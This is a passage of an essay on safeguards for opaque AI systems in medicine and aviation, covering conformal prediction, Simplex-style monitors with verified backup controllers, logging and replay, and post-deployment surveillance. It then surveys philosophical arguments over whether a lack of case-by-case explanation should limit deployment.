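The guarantee is an average over cases, so the chance that one patient's list contains the right diagnosis may be higher or lower. Suppose the hospital achieves 90% on 1,000 patients, of whom 900 are adults and 100 are children. The lists could contain the right diagnosis for 855 adults (95%) and only 45 children (45%). A doctor who reads "90%" beside a child's list would be badly misled. The hospital can calculate a separate threshold for children if it has enough past cases, but it can't do this for every combination of age, illness and history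 that makes a patient unusual.

The average also includes variation in which past patients were chosen. With only nine patients, there is about a one in five chance that the threshold will produce lists that are right less than 70% of the time in the long run. A larger sample makes this much less likely.

The 90% applies to all the lists together, so a hospital can't rely on it if it acts automatically on lists with one diagnosis and refers longer ones to a doctor. If 500 lists have one diagnosis and are right 82% of the time, while 500 longer lists include the correct diagnosis 98% of the time, the average is 90%, but the hospital acts wrongly in 18% of the cases it automates.

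The guarantee no longer holds if new cases stop resembling old ones, as they might after an epidemic or a change of scanner. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies the method to simulated test flights of an aircraft whose exact handling is unknown. It treats the real aircraft as one more random draw from the range of simulated aircraft. The guarantee would not cover a new design that handled unlike any of them, and flight tests are run partly to find such surprises.

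A doctor can use a list to decide which alternative to test for, but the list doesn't show why a diagnosis was included or left out. Using a list also makes blame harder to assign. If a patient's true illness wasn't on his list, the hospital can reply that the method is expected to fail one time in ten, and his case alone can't show that anything went wrong.

### A monitor with a simple backup

Aviation engineers can sometimes guarantee safety for an entire flight. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the backup when the aircraft gets close to danger. Using a second neural network as the backup would be less useful, because both networks might have the same faults and fail together.

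The backup can be far less capable than the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this difference fundamental to the design. A drone's learned controller might navigate between buildings and plan a delivery, while the backup only has to stop the drone from hitting anything.

Suppose a drone must stay above 500 feet, and a monitor can switch control from its main controller to a backup that levels the drone off. Levelling off from the steepest dive the drone can make takes 120 feet. At 700 feet, the backup could still level the drone off at 580 feet, so the monitor lets the dive continue. At 620 feet, the monitor has to switch to the backup. Nobody needs to know why the main controller started the dive, and the guarantee also covers manoeuvres that no engineer imagined. It holds only if the altitude reading is right, the drone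 moves as the engineers' model predicts and the backup works when it takes over.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a smoother version called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. Instead of switching suddenly, it blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, began now. The constant β determines how early the backup takes effect. The backup has a 5% share of the command when βh is 3 and a 37% share when βh is 1. It has full control when the margin reaches zero.

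During five flights in September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits set by an aircraft's guardrails. The guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of forbidden airspace. Singletary, who runs a company that sells this kind of technology, and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, although the aircraft exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Their mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point flying without wind, and the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed.

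The tests didn't include a learned controller. The proof doesn't depend on who or what gives the commands, but an AI agent might push the aircraft into situations the pilot didn't try. According to The Air Current, machine-learning agents have flown the same aircraft under an older system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. Kohler (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the Air Force put an outside developer's autonomous agent on the aircraft in April 2026 and tested improved rules for keeping autonomous vehicles within set limits, but gives no results.

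Some projects use a person as the backup. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying another modified F-16, with a pilot on board who can take control by flipping a switch. That pilot has to notice trouble in time, which the Asiana crew failed to do. In NASA's drone tests, which Ancel (2024) describes, the safety system ran independently of the autopilot, and either that system or a pilot could start an emergency manoeuvre.

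This safeguard has fewer uses in medicine because there is often no safe default. A fighter jet can turn away from a boundary and sort out the problem later, but a program that diagnoses sepsis has no equivalent, since both treating and not treating can harm the patient. Simple limits are still possible in some cases. For example, separate code can stop an infusion pump from exceeding a maximum dose, whatever a learned program recommends.

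After an incident, the monitor's record shows when the backup took over and which limit was at risk. Engineers can use this to decide where to start looking, but it doesn't explain why the controller was steering toward the ground.

### Frozen versions and replay

Investigators can learn more if they can rerun the system. To make this possible, the developer freezes each version, so any change to the model, its settings or its software requires a new version. The operator keeps a copy of every version and logs the exact input, the output and what people did with it.

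Freezing also keeps test results relevant. Pan and colleagues say the operator should document every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. For AI agents, they want logs to also cover tool use, the agent's memory and the checks on what it may do.

Replay lets investigators reliably reconstruct an error if the log is complete and the system is repeatable, but it doesn't prevent the first error. If the operator of a language model hasn't made it deterministic, investigators could rerun the request behind a harmful answer many times without seeing that answer again.

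When replay works, an engineer can rerun the case with altered inputs to look for a counterfactual explanation, which may help the patient contest the decision and the developer correct the model. Replay is therefore the closest substitute for an explanation among the safeguards, though the engineer still has to guess which inputs to change.

Logs are also useful for assigning blame. In PRAIM, the program's alert appeared for 2,233 examinations that a radiologist had judged clear. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156. If a woman in the rejected group later turned out to have had cancer, the log would show that the program had flagged her mammogram and a radiologist had overruled it. A court would still have to decide whether overruling it was reasonable, but it wouldn't have to rely on the radiologist's memory.

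### Surveillance after release

A frozen system stays the same while patients, equipment and working habits change. Google's mammography program did well on 115,973 past examinations from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. Researchers then ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the new mammograms differed enough from the old ones that the program needed a new threshold for flagging a woman. With the old threshold, the error rates from the first study would have been a poor guide to the program's performance at these sites.

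Surveillance limits how long a problem can continue, but some patients are harmed before anyone detects it. Suppose a program's error rate rises from 5% to 7%. In 100 cases, the hospital would expect seven errors instead of five, a difference well within normal variation. In 1,000 cases, it would expect 70 instead of 50, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but by then about 20 more patients would have had a wrong result.

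To measure an AI program's accuracy, a hospital has to find out which results were wrong. Cancers that the program misses may take two years to appear, and some patients will by then have moved to another hospital. Staff can get an earlier warning by tracking the program's scores. If the share of mammograms that the program labels "normal" suddenly drops from 57% to 45%, something has changed, though nobody yet knows whether the new results are worse.

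Operators also need to count how often they use a system. Ten reports of missed cancers in 1,000 examinations are a much higher rate of reported misses than ten in a million. Without such totals, Pan and colleagues would use incident reports only to classify causes, not to estimate failure rates.

With good records, engineers can learn from errors that nobody can explain individually. If most of the missed cancers come from one manufacturer's scanner, the hospital can stop using the program on that scanner before anyone knows why. The same records might help a patient contest a result. She may be unable to tell from an explanation of her own scan whether the program was mistaken, but evidence that it misses a third of cancers in women like her is a good reason to demand a second reading.

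## Should the lack of case-by-case explanation limit deployment?

Referral, monitoring and the other safeguards reduce the harm a black box can do, but they leave some errors uncorrected and don't give patients reasons for its outputs. A hospital considering such a program has to decide whether the safeguards are enough. Philosophers and doctors disagree about this, and most of their arguments concern medicine.

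### Treatments nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London made a well-known case for permitting black boxes in 2019. As Hatherley and colleagues recount in their 2023 paper, he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and that nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors may use a treatment that nobody can explain if good trials show that it helps.
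2. Good trials can show in the same way that a black-box program is accurate.
3. Choosing a less accurate program harms patients unless it brings them some other benefit.
4. So a hospital should choose programs by their tested performance, and shouldn't reject one only because nobody can explain its outputs.

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". He also thinks plausible explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than other breast cancer operations, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning. Trials eventually showed the theory was false.

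London argues that a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk was right about how often they died under the usual care, but that it would have been a mistake to use it to predict who would die without that care. He would therefore limit each program to the decisions for which someone has tested it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. This is a good diagnosis of the error, but the researchers in the 1990s noticed it only because they saw the asthma rule in a readable model.

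Grote disputes the second premise. If a drug trial includes the relevant kinds of patient, doctors can usually expect similar effects elsewhere, but a program's results may not hold even at another hospital in the same city, because that hospital may use different cameras or label its data differently. He cites a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed eye specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many photographs that the program couldn't grade.

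*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many programs change as they take in new information. A developer can prevent this by freezing the program, but the world around it still changes. In the paper's example, a program learns that patients from one postcode, where a factory emits toxins, tend to have severe cancers. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the program may keep overestimating the risk to people who live there.

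Ordinary monitoring might not reveal this mistake. A cancer that a program misses usually becomes apparent eventually, but once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can find out whether it would have stayed harmless. Véliz and colleagues think that only a randomised trial would expose the unnecessary operations. Someone reading an interpretable model might also see that it used the postcode and ask why.

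These replies show that one successful trial is weaker evidence for a program than for a drug, but not that a hospital should choose a less accurate program. London could accept them and ask for local tests and repeated trials, since he already wants hospitals to keep auditing a program after introducing it.

### The AI surgeon

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for permitting black-box AI by asking whether people would want an AI surgeon to be illegal if it cured more patients than a human surgeon but couldn't explain how it worked.

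Suppose the AI surgeon cures 90 of every 100 patients and the human cures 80. Banning the AI would then leave ten more patients in every 100 uncured, and it would be hard to convince any of them that an explanation was worth more than a cure. As some evidence of public opinion, Hatherley and colleagues report that a 2021 study of two citizens' juries found that people were less likely to rank explanation above accuracy in health care than in other fields.

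However, the example is unusually favourable to the black box, because the patient already knows both success rates and no doctor has to judge the AI's individual decisions before they take effect. The benefit of a program that advises a doctor also depends on what she does with the advice. Moreover, the 90% is an average, so a patient with a rare heart condition should prefer the AI only if it cures a larger share of patients like him than the human surgeon does, and the trial may have included too few of them to tell.

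To give informed consent, a patient needs to know his own odds more than how an AI surgeon chooses where to cut. Geoffrey Hinton's question, whether an AI surgeon that can't explain itself should be illegal even if it has a higher cure rate than a human, is therefore a strong objection to a complete ban. But it doesn't help a hospital decide what to do when it has only an average cure rate from somewhere else.

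### Trust in a reliable process

London relies mainly on trials of results. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a broader account of when doctors may believe a program's results, which they call computational reliabilism. In their example, a program calculates chemotherapy doses. A doctor is justified in believing that a dose is right, even if she doesn't follow the calculation, as long as the program is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

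They list four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, and can test its robustness by checking whether a result reflects something real or only a quirk of the model. The other two kinds are the track record of such systems and expert judgement.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that transparency could replace this evidence. If a hospital adds a second program that diagrams what the first one is doing, the doctor needs a reason to trust the diagram. A third program that explained the second would raise the same problem. This is a good argument against relying on post hoc explanations alone. It is much weaker against a model that people can follow directly, such as Rudin's three-rule arrest model, because nobody needs a second program to read it.

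Their conclusion is narrower than London's, because being justified in believing an output doesn't settle what to do about it. They describe a program that reliably detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe, while another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both accept the forecast, but people still have to weigh the harm of delaying treatment against the harm of treating unnecessarily.

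Grote objects that the account sets too low a standard. Its formal definition compares a reliable process with an unreliable one that got lucky, so a program that slightly improves on a poor predecessor could count as reliable. It also doesn't say how accurate or robust a medical program must be. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma discuss reliability as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

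Another objection is that a program's recommendation may already include the value judgement that Durán and Jongsma leave to people. Véliz and colleagues imagine a black box that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The doctor and patient can't tell whether the recommendation puts longer life ahead of less pain. Suppose one treatment gives patients an average of 14 more months of life with severe side effects, and another gives 12 months with mild ones. A program trained to maximise survival will recommend the first, and a patient who would prefer the second may never hear about it.

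Durán and Jongsma suggest that such a program should rank several suitable treatments and that the patient should hear the risks of each. The patient could then choose the second-ranked treatment without anyone understanding the program's calculation. This works when the value judgement lies in the choice between treatments, but not when it is built into what the program measures, for example through a definition of a "normal" body that developers used to label the training data. Finding such a judgement requires examining how the developers made the program, which is possible even if its individual outputs remain unexplained.

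### A less accurate program that doctors use better

Hatherley and colleagues accept that accuracy matters but deny that it decides the question. Their argument has three steps:

1. Patients' health depends on what clinicians do with a program's outputs, as well as on how accurate the outputs are.
2. Clinicians are more likely to reject or misuse outputs from a program they don't understand.
3. So a less accurate program that clinicians understand can sometimes be better for patients.

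The evidence cited for the second premise is research on algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice from a program. Experts are more prone to it than other people. It is also more common after users have seen a program make even a minor mistake, and when they regard the program as opaque.

If doctors often refuse to use an opaque program, it could prevent fewer errors than a less accurate program that they can interpret. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that doctors alone make 800 errors in 10,000 cases, an opaque program makes 300 and an interpretable one makes 500. If doctors use the opaque program in half of the cases, the total is 150 + 400 = 550 errors. If they use the interpretable program in 90% of cases, the total is 450 + 80 = 530. The opaque program would result in fewer errors than this only if doctors used it in more than 54% of cases.

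Hatherley and colleagues add that if clinicians widely prefer programs they understand, developers have a reason to build such programs even if the preference is a prejudice. This is sensible advice for a developer who wants to sell a product next year, but as a permanent policy it would let doctors' prejudice harm their patients. A hospital could first try to change the doctors' minds by showing them how well a program they don't understand has performed on their own patients.

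The two sides are closer than they sound. London objects to a blanket preference for simpler models, while Hatherley and colleagues reject a blanket preference for accuracy but say explicitly that opaque programs may be acceptable in medicine. They disagree mainly about how much better people use a program they understand, which is a factual question.

### How many errors would users have to catch?

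Suppose doctors use both programs in every case. Per 10,000 cases, the opaque program makes 300 errors and the interpretable one makes 500. If doctors catch and correct 10% of the opaque program's errors, 270 remain. The interpretable program leaves fewer than 270 only if doctors catch and correct more than 46% of its errors, or 230 of the 500.

More generally, the interpretable program wins if

c > 1 − (E₁ ÷ E₂) × (1 − d)

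Here E₁ is the number of errors the opaque program makes, and d is the share of them that users catch. E₂ is the number of errors the interpretable program makes, and c is the share of those that users catch. The result depends heavily on how much the two programs differ in accuracy.

| Opaque program's errors | Interpretable program's errors | Share of opaque program's errors that users catch | Share of interpretable program's errors that users must catch |
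|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 500 | 0% | more than 40% |
| 300 | 500 | 10% | more than 46% |
| 300 | 500 | 30% | more than 58% |
| 300 | 330 | 10% | more than 18% |
| 300 | 300 | 10% | more than 10% |

The gap in the kidney study is more realistic. Its single decision tree would make about 2,120 errors in 10,000 cases and XGBoost about 1,850. If reviewers caught 10% of XGBoost's errors, they would have to catch about 21% of the tree's to leave the same number uncaught. Raising the catch rate from 10% to 21% seems much more achievable than raising it to 46%, although nobody has measured either improvement for kidneys.

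Users can also reject correct outputs, which offsets some of the benefit of catching errors. The interpretable program is right in 9,500 cases, and if its users wrongly overrule 1% of these, they add 95 errors. The share of the program's own errors that they must catch then rises from 46% to 65%, assuming that users of the opaque program never overrule correct outputs.

None of the experiments with clinicians has shown that explanations raise the share of errors they catch by close to 36 percentage points. In the apartment-price experiment, people who saw a simple model's calculation were worse at spotting its large mistakes. On present evidence, the possibility that explanations help people catch errors rarely justifies a large loss of accuracy, though it could justify a small one.

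### What the count leaves out

The calculation counts every error equally, whether it is a missed cancer or an unnecessary scan, so a hospital would have to weight errors by the harm they do before relying on the total.

Comparing total errors also leaves out which patients are affected. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 patients belong to a minority group. The opaque program could make 100 of its 300 errors on them, an error rate of 10%, compared with about 2% for everyone else. If the interpretable program had an error rate of 5% in both groups, it would make 200 more errors overall but halve the rate for the minority. Someone could reasonably prefer the opaque program for the majority and the interpretable one for the minority, or decide that neither is acceptable yet.

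Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, argue that interpretability makes such biases easier to find. They describe a health insurance algorithm, applied to millions of Americans every year, that was biased against Black people. Researchers found the bias without seeing the algorithm's reasoning, but they needed large, detailed data sets, and Yoon and colleagues think that seeing the reasoning would have made the bias much easier to uncover. The example supports interpretability as an aid to auditors, but it also shows that auditors can sometimes find bias without it.

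One program distinguished huskies from wolves by looking for snow in the background. It would score well on any test whose photographs had the same pattern. Developers who could see what the program relied on would find the flaw before release. But they would only need to inspect the program once, or check a sample of its outputs, so this example doesn't show that every patient must receive an explanation.

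If many hospitals buy the same program, their errors are no longer independent. Suppose patients send their scans to two hospitals, each of which uses a program that is wrong 3% of the time. Both programs will be wrong in about nine of 10,000 cases if their errors are unrelated, but if the hospitals use the same deterministic program, both will be wrong in 300, and the second opinion adds no information. Interpretable programs can also fail together, though more people have a chance of noticing a flaw in a rule they can read.

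Finally, the count leaves out anything that happens after the doctor acts. A patient who can contest a decision may get an error corrected later, and may value being able to contest it even if the decision turns out to be right.

### Reasons a person can use

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to respond to decisions about them and to contest those decisions. If a program rejects a patient for a treatment, he might be able to change whatever counted against him, such as smoking, or show that his record contained a mistake. He can do neither if he doesn't know what the decision was based on. If he has a claim to such control over decisions that seriously affect him, a hospital wrongs him by relying on a system that can't provide this information, however accurate the system is.

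*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025), which also discusses London's comparison with aspirin and lithium, argues that medicine involves relationships between people as well as cures, and that patients want to make their own choices or share them with a doctor. It suggests that a black box's deliberations arguably can't count as reasons, because nobody can follow or evaluate them. If a machine's conclusions lead a hospital to treat people differently, that is a reason to prefer systems whose reasoning people can follow.

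One reply is that patients can often get what they need without an explanation of the program's calculation. From a counterfactual explanation, for example, a patient could learn that he would have qualified if he didn't smoke. For patients deciding on treatment, Grote prefers a general description of how the program works, from a doctor or in a consent form, to a technical explanation of one output, which he thinks would burden them.

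The strength of the argument depends on what the patient is contesting. If a program reports that a lump is malignant, a biopsy can show whether it is right, so the patient loses little by not knowing how the program reached its answer. But no test can show that a patient should have received a kidney or an intensive-care bed that the program gave to someone else. The patient can contest that decision only by challenging its grounds, and so has a much stronger claim to know them.

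### Who answers for a mistake?

Explanations also affect who is responsible when something goes wrong. Yoon and colleagues compare two cases in which a well-tested program mistakes Covid-19 for a cold and a patient who needs a ventilator goes home. In one, the doctor understands the program's faulty reasoning and follows it anyway. In the other, she can't see the reasoning. They conclude that she bears more responsibility in the first case, and that the developers and testers may bear relatively more in the second.

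They illustrate the confusion with a lawsuit about a woman who died after her doctor prescribed two weight-loss drugs that a program had recommended. The combination was unsafe for her. A medical expert said that the doctor should have used his own judgement. The court first ruled for both the doctor and the software company, partly because it thought the expert knew too little about programming. That decision was successfully appealed.

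Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors are already responsible for how they use MRI scanners, though few could fully explain how the scanners work. This argument is convincing when a doctor uses a tested program as instructed, but it leaves open who is responsible for an error that neither the doctor nor the developer could have foreseen.

Yampolskiy thinks this problem will grow as systems become more capable. He quotes a warning that if nobody can foresee what an AI will do, the law is unlikely to encourage good effects or deter bad ones, and people may use AI to harm others without being able to pay for the injuries. He concludes that unpredictability will always rule out completely safe AI, though people can still build safer AI.

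This doesn't mean that unexplained decisions should be banned. Doctors aren't completely safe either, and a program that can only label a scan "suspicious" or "clear" can surprise its users in far fewer ways than the superintelligence in Yampolskiy's proof. A regulator could address the uncompensated injuries directly by requiring operators to carry insurance.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* warns about failures that nobody can anticipate, so its warning is a reason to limit some interpretable systems as well as some black boxes.

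### Is it fair to ask more of machines than of people?

Human experts often can't explain their judgements either. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Hinton makes this point with the example of a handwritten number. People recognise it at once, as a neural network does, but can't explain how.

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is unfair to demand more transparency from AI systems than from human decision-makers. Hatherley and colleagues quote their observation that people are often mistaken about their real motives, and that inventing reasons afterwards hides this. A radiologist who says she recalled a patient because of a blurred edge may have been reacting to something else. On this argument, if hospitals accept her reasons without being able to check them, they can't reject a program on the grounds that its reasons are hidden.

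Günther and Kasirzadeh disagreed in a 2022 paper. As Grote summarises their reply, technical systems malfunction because people designed them badly, and people must be able to examine the technical details to correct the design. Véliz and colleagues similarly contrast algorithms with drugs, since how aspirin works is a fact of nature, while how an algorithm works depends on us.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's reply is a good reason for developers to let auditors examine the training data, the code and the tests, but it doesn't show that a patient should receive a better explanation for a program's individual output than for a doctor's judgment. A rule that required an explanation of the program's output in every case but accepted the radiologist's explanation unchecked would still be a double standard.

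It is fair to require much more evidence about the results of a program that reads scans than about a radiologist's. An undetected flaw in the program can harm more patients than one radiologist's bad habit, because it can affect every hospital that uses the program. The evidence is also easier to collect, since a hospital can test a program on 10,000 old scans in an afternoon and repeat the test exactly, which it can't do with a person. These differences give less support to requiring better explanations for the program's individual outputs than for a radiologist's decisions.

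A doctor's explanation lets other people hold her to her stated reason, even if it wasn't her real one. If she says she refused surgery because a patient's heart was weak, he can ask for a heart test, and her colleagues can ask why she operated on someone with a weaker heart. A hospital that uses a black-box system can keep this accountability by requiring a named doctor to give her own reasons for accepting the system's advice, as long as she has reasons of her own.

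### Five possible rules

The arguments lead to different policies. The table applies them to the programs that make 300 and 500 errors in 10,000 cases.

| Rule | Effect in the example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban black boxes in high-stakes work | The hospital must use the program with 500 errors | It gives up accuracy that may save lives |
| Limit black boxes according to stakes and reversibility | It depends on whether someone can correct an error in time | High stakes are also where accuracy is worth most |
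| Require an interpretable model if one is equally accurate | The black box stays, because 500 errors isn't equal to 300 | Somebody has to define "equal" |
| Let patients choose | Each patient picks a program, or a doctor without one | One patient's choice can affect others |
| Require validation and monitoring | The black box stays while its results hold up | Patients still get no reasons |

A ban on uninterpretable models is the easiest rule to enforce, if regulators can agree on which models count as interpretable. If doctors catch 10% of either program's errors, the ban would leave 450 errors in every 10,000 cases instead of 270, and the 180 additional errors would fall on patients who might never have asked for an explanation. To justify that, a regulator would have to show that interpretability prevents more harm than the count includes, for example by exposing biases that tests miss.

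Existing law may already act as a partial ban on opaque AI in some fields. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, claimed in 2025 that opacity keeps AI out of some legally regulated uses. This is plausible where an organisation must give specific reasons for a refusal. It applies less to medicine, where opaque systems are often legal if there is good evidence about their results. His claim doesn't show that such laws are mistaken, since their purpose may be to prevent decisions that people can't contest.

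Limiting black boxes by stakes alone would exclude Hinton's hypothetical AI surgeon from the operations in which it would save the most lives. Reversibility is a better guide, because a correctable error does less harm. It may even justify different rules for different outputs of the same program. Further tests will usually correct a wrongly flagged mammogram within weeks, but a woman whose mammogram is wrongly cleared may not be screened again for two years. A rule based on reversibility would let the program recall women by itself before it let the program clear them, although clearing them saves radiologists the most work.

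Reversibility is an imperfect criterion for limiting deployment because doing nothing can also be irreversible. A rule that prevents an opaque program from recommending an urgent operation protects patients from unnecessary surgery, but some patients who need the operation will die waiting for a human decision. A safe alternative is often easier to find in aviation, where EASA applies this kind of limit by refusing to accept trained networks in the most critical software.

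Rudin's rule, that nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well, avoids most of these drawbacks, but equal performance is hard to measure. If two models each have a true error rate of 3% and developers test them on separate sets of 10,000 cases, the results will often differ by 20 errors or more by chance. A regulator would have to decide in advance how large a difference to allow, and whether the models must be equal overall or in every important group of patients. It would also have to decide how hard a developer must look for an equally good interpretable model before claiming that none exists. Otherwise, a company that preferred to sell a black box could make one poor attempt at an interpretable model and stop.

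Letting patients choose between the interpretable program and the one with the best odds would respect both sides' values. But an unconscious patient can't choose, and a hospital may be able to afford only one program. Individual choice also can't settle how to allocate kidneys, because a method that favours one patient denies a kidney to another, and passengers on the same aircraft can't each choose a different collision-avoidance system.

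London's argument most directly supports validation with monitoring. Given the replies to it, a hospital would have to test the program on its own patients and equipment, compare error rates between groups, and repeat the tests as conditions changed. It would also need occasional randomised trials to detect overtreatment. This would be expensive for a small hospital, which might have too few cases to detect any but very large problems.

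These arguments best support combining Rudin's rule with validation and monitoring. A developer would first have to look for an interpretable model that performs equally well. If there was none, the hospital could use the black box for the kinds of decisions it had been tested on, as long as monitoring showed that it still performed well. People would still lack grounds to challenge decisions made with the black box, so decisions that allocate something scarce need an additional rule. A patient passed over for a kidney could have the right to know which facts counted against him and to have his case decided again by a doctor who can overrule the program.
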